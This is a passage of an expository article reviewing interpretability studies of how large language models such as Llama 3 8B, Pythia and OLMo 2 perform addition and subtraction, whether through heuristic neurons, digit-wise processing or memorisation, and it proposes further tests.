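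In the second test, they took a single problem, used its operands and correct answer to work out which rules it fits, and disabled the neurons that match those rules most closely. This did far more damage than disabling the same number of neurons whose rules the problem does not fit.

The labels therefore help predict which neurons the model needs for a problem. This is good evidence that the neurons matter, but weaker evidence that the model doesn't use an algorithm. A model that subtracted column by column would also need neurons that raise the score of 158 at the end, and disabling them would have the same effect.

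### Different neurons without a switch

The rules suggest that similar problems use different but overlapping sets of neurons. Both 226 − 68 = 158 and 226 − 66 = 160 fit the rule for results from 150 to 180, but only the first fits the rule for a second operand ending in 8, and only the second fits the rule for results that are multiples of 8. As the operands change, a few rules stop applying and others start, but the model never switches from one method to another.

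This makes it harder to show that the model switches between looking up a sum and computing it. Each of these two problems may need neurons that the other does not, but the model reaches both answers by adding up the contributions of whichever rules apply. To demonstrate a switch, researchers would also have to show that the two sets of neurons combine information in different ways.

None of the rule types concerns carrying, so a neuron that responded whenever the units carry would have received another label or been among the 9% without one. We therefore cannot tell from the study whether Llama 3 has carry neurons. The study also did not compare frequent operands with rare ones.

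Naganna and colleagues found no sign that the model switches circuits between formats. They took problems that the model solved in code or words but failed in symbols, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run to the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from the circuit's state. However, the copied activity came from a run that was about to give the right answer, so copying may simply have transferred that answer. The result shows that the same neurons write the answer in each format, but the earlier steps could still differ.

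### What the selection leaves out

Both studies searched for neurons using only problems that the model had solved. This excludes few addition problems for Llama 3 8B, which got 97% of them right. But Nikankin and colleagues repeated their analysis on Pythia-6.9B, which solved 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions, and on GPT-J, which solved 23% and 9%. The circuits they found there describe how those models solve a minority of problems, perhaps the easiest ones.

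The search could also miss memorised sums. There are 90,601 sums with operands from 0 to 300, so a neuron that stores only one of them would almost never affect the 100 problems used for ranking. But the selected neurons also worked on a separate set of 100 problems, which is evidence against a complete lookup table. Llama 3 could still combine general rules with a few memorised sums.

### Failures and training

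Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems the model solved with 50 it failed, to test whether it fails because too few heuristics apply or because those that apply contribute too little to the correct answer. The failed problems matched more heuristic neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. The neurons' combined contribution to the correct answer was slightly weaker on the failed problems, which supports the second.

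The difference was small, and it may not be the right quantity to measure. An answer wins only if it scores higher than the alternatives. In the example with invented scores, an extra point for 155 would tie it with 158, even with 158's total unchanged. The comparison measured only the push towards the correct answer, so it would miss such failures.

To see how the rules develop, Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved between training steps 23,000 and 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons formed gradually. At each earlier stage, the neurons in this final set already accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution. Disabling the 25 best-matching neurons per layer for each problem brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. The researchers conclude that a separate algorithmic mechanism is unlikely.

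This is a reasonable conclusion about Pythia, but a model that ends up solving 30% of additions is unlikely to contain a finished addition algorithm. The disabling test also has the same weakness as before, since an algorithm would also need neurons to write its answer.

### Pieces of a digit-by-digit process

Baeumel and colleagues found neurons in Llama 3 8B that each mainly affect one digit of the answer. They suggest that the heuristics may be parts of a more orderly process. For example, a neuron that responds to even results could belong to the group that handles the units digit, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 could belong to the group that handles the hundreds digit.

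Baeumel and colleagues took the 20 neurons most sensitive to each column in each of ten layers and plotted how their activity depended on the digits. Many followed a clear rule, which usually matched the column. For example, the neuron for even results was in the units group, and the one for 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. The researchers call these results preliminary and do not report how many neurons fit this pattern.

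The match is partly due to how the neurons were selected. A neuron is in the units group because its activity follows the units digits, so its rule will probably concern the units. A more informative test would start with the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues labelled and count how many depend on a single column.

Some heuristic neurons clearly do not just pick out numbers that share a digit. Whether a number is even or a multiple of 5 depends only on its last digit, but whether it is a multiple of 8 depends on its last three. The ten numbers that the multiples-of-8 neuron favours most, including 192, 384 and 576, are all multiples of 8 and have no digit in common.

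Even the neurons in the digit groups respond to more than their own column. Baeumel and colleagues compared the activity of the units group on pairs of sums with the same units digits. In layer 15, the average similarity was 0.84 for these pairs and 0.72 for random pairs, on a scale where 1 means identical activity. The units digits affect the pattern, but much of it is common to all sums, and some of it changes even when the units digits stay the same.

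The digit groups also work side by side in the same layers, and Baeumel and colleagues selected them using problems without carries. Their evidence supports separate work on each digit, but it does not show that the model works through the columns in order, passing a result from one to the next. A problem like 226 − 68, which requires borrowing twice, would test that better.

### When partial rules make an algorithm

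A method can consist of many partial rules and still be an algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes small networks that do modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number. Each neuron raises the scores of a class of numbers that contains the answer, and the network outputs the number with the highest total. The paper shows that this is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders.

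Subtraction can work in the same way. For 226 − 68, the remainders after dividing by 7 are 2 and 5, so the remainder of the difference is 2 − 5 = −3, which is equivalent to 4 modulo 7. The corresponding remainders for 8 and 9 are 6 and 5. The only number from 0 to 503 with all three remainders is 158. A model would need 7² + 8² + 9² = 194 facts about pairs of remainders to solve all 45,451 subtractions with operands up to 300 and no negative result. This would be an algorithm in the sense used here, with remainders as its intermediate values.

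Unlike an arbitrary collection of rules, the 194 facts cover every case and can all be described by a short instruction. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) requires an algorithm to be a succinct description of the programs that carry it out. If the only accurate account of Llama 3's subtraction were a list of 3,200 neurons with their individual exceptions, that list would not meet this requirement even if every answer were right.

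Llama 3 seems to have rules of both kinds. The ten numbers that one neuron in layer 31 favours most all end in 63 or 64, whatever their hundreds digit. Such a rule could belong to a regular system that covers every ending. The neuron for 250 to 259, in the same layer, helps only with answers in that range, although other neurons may cover the neighbouring ranges.

The model's 97% accuracy is evidence that it doesn't use an exact algorithm for sums in this range, since it gets roughly 2,700 of the 90,601 wrong. Some of these errors may come from the bare prompt, because the model solved all 1,000 of Baeumel and colleagues' sums, which had no carries and followed a worked example.

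A more direct test would force each neuron to follow its label exactly, with the same activity on every problem that fits the label and none on the rest. Nikankin and colleagues note that neurons can be irregular. For example, one may respond to most even first operands but miss 226. If the rules are a noisy version of an algorithm, the model should keep its correct answers and fix some of its errors, including on problems not used for labelling. If the correct answers depend on the irregularities, accuracy should fall. The test would need accurate labels, because inaccurate ones would also lower accuracy.

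Models may differ in how much they depend on wave-like directions. In *Beyond the Readout*, the directions that most resemble periodic waves accounted for 84% of the effect of swapping answers in Llama 3.1 8B but only 23% in Gemma 4 12B, which seems to spread its number information more widely.

### Weights used by many inputs and by few

Another way to look for memorisation is to examine how widely a model uses each part of its weights. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo 2 7B in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They measured the curvature of the model's loss, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values in a given direction.

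Averaging over many texts separates widely used directions from narrowly used ones. Suppose a small change in one direction raises the loss by 0.1 on each of 1,000 passages, so the average rise is 0.1. A change in another direction raises the loss by 10 on a single memorised passage and has no effect on the others, so the average rise is 0.01. The second direction looks ten times flatter on average, even though its effect on the memorised passage is 100 times as large as the first direction's.

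Merullo and colleagues split the MLP weights into components, each of which turns one input pattern into one output pattern. They estimated the average curvature of each component from about 20 million tokens of training text. In three late layers, they kept the components with the highest curvature, which made up 60% of the total, and removed the rest. They chose the layers where the edit best suppressed memorised text without harming the model's general performance.

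For comparison, they used Balanced Subnet, an existing method that learns which individual weights to remove so that a model forgets a given set of passages.

| Test | Original model | Low-curvature components removed | Balanced Subnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| GSM8K word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
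| Counting objects | 62.4% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 23.4% | 15.8% | 22.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, computer science | 26.1% | 26.3% | 25.1% |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |

On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, removing the low-curvature components lowered the mathematics score by about a third but barely affected the computer science score. Scores in business, chemistry and physics, which also involve calculation, fell by 4 to 6 points. Accuracy also fell on questions that require recalling facts, unless the prompt supplied the source.

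On one GSM8K problem, the edit damaged only the final addition. The problem asks for the total number of sheep in three cities. The original and edited models both worked out correctly, in the same words, that the cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The original model added these to get 260, and the edited model got 220. Merullo and colleagues note that the two models' solutions are not always this similar.

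General damage to the model does not explain the loss of arithmetic. Balanced Subnet made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text than the curvature edit did, yet left most of the arithmetic intact. It also removed most of the memorised passages, so a model can lose these without losing its arithmetic. But after Balanced Subnet the model could still recite 60% of a separate set of famous quotations, compared with 16% after the curvature edit, so memorised sums might have survived as well.

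### Memorised sums or narrowly used machinery

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. OLMo 2 may have memorised the arithmetic problems, or it may calculate with precise directions that it rarely uses for anything else. They think their results fit both the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe and a more sophisticated structure such as the number helix.

The second explanation deserves particular weight because sums are rare in ordinary text. Even a perfect addition algorithm would go unused on most passages, so its components would have low average curvature. If one passage in 1,000 contains a sum, a component that helps with every sum would affect only those passages, and a component that stores one of 10,000 equally common sums would affect one passage in 10 million. Both could fall below the cutoff in a sample of general text.

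Measuring the curvature on sums alone would distinguish the shared component from the stored sum, because the shared component would affect every example while the stored sum would still affect only one in 10,000. Researchers could measure curvature on half of the sums, keep only the components with the highest curvature and test the model on the other half. If the model still adds well, it relies on shared components; otherwise, it probably relies on memorised sums. Heuristic neurons should have intermediate curvature, since a rule for results from 150 to 180 applies to many problems but not to most.

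Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, show that the choice of data can matter this much. They trained a small network to classify photographs and gave 10% of the training images wrong labels, which it could only memorise. In one late layer, keeping the high-curvature directions preserved accuracy on ordinary images while weakening the memory of the wrong labels, but only if they measured curvature on correctly labelled images. When they included the wrong labels, the method separated memorised labels from ordinary classification less well.

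Whether low curvature marks memorisation also depends on the layer. Another experiment added 500 images of random noise to the training data. Keeping about 45 directions in the first layer left accuracy on photographs almost unchanged and reduced accuracy on the noise images to under 30%. In the last layer, no number of directions separated the photographs from the noise images. An edit to three layers of OLMo 2 based on general text therefore cannot show by itself that the model memorised its sums.

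Researchers could run a second test with sums that the model cannot have memorised. OLMo 2's training text is public, so they could compare two-digit sums that occur in it with random six-digit sums that do not. If the edit removes only memorised answers, accuracy should fall on the two-digit sums but not on the six-digit ones. A similar fall on both would suggest that the edit damages a mechanism the model uses for addition in general, although the model might still have memorised parts of the longer sums.

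Operand frequency could also help decide whether sums are stored like facts. The edit damaged recall of rare facts the most. Accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed. If sums are stored like facts, the edit should lower accuracy more on sums with rare operands than on equally difficult sums with common ones. Merullo and colleagues do not report accuracy by operand, but the model, its training text and the code for the edit are public.
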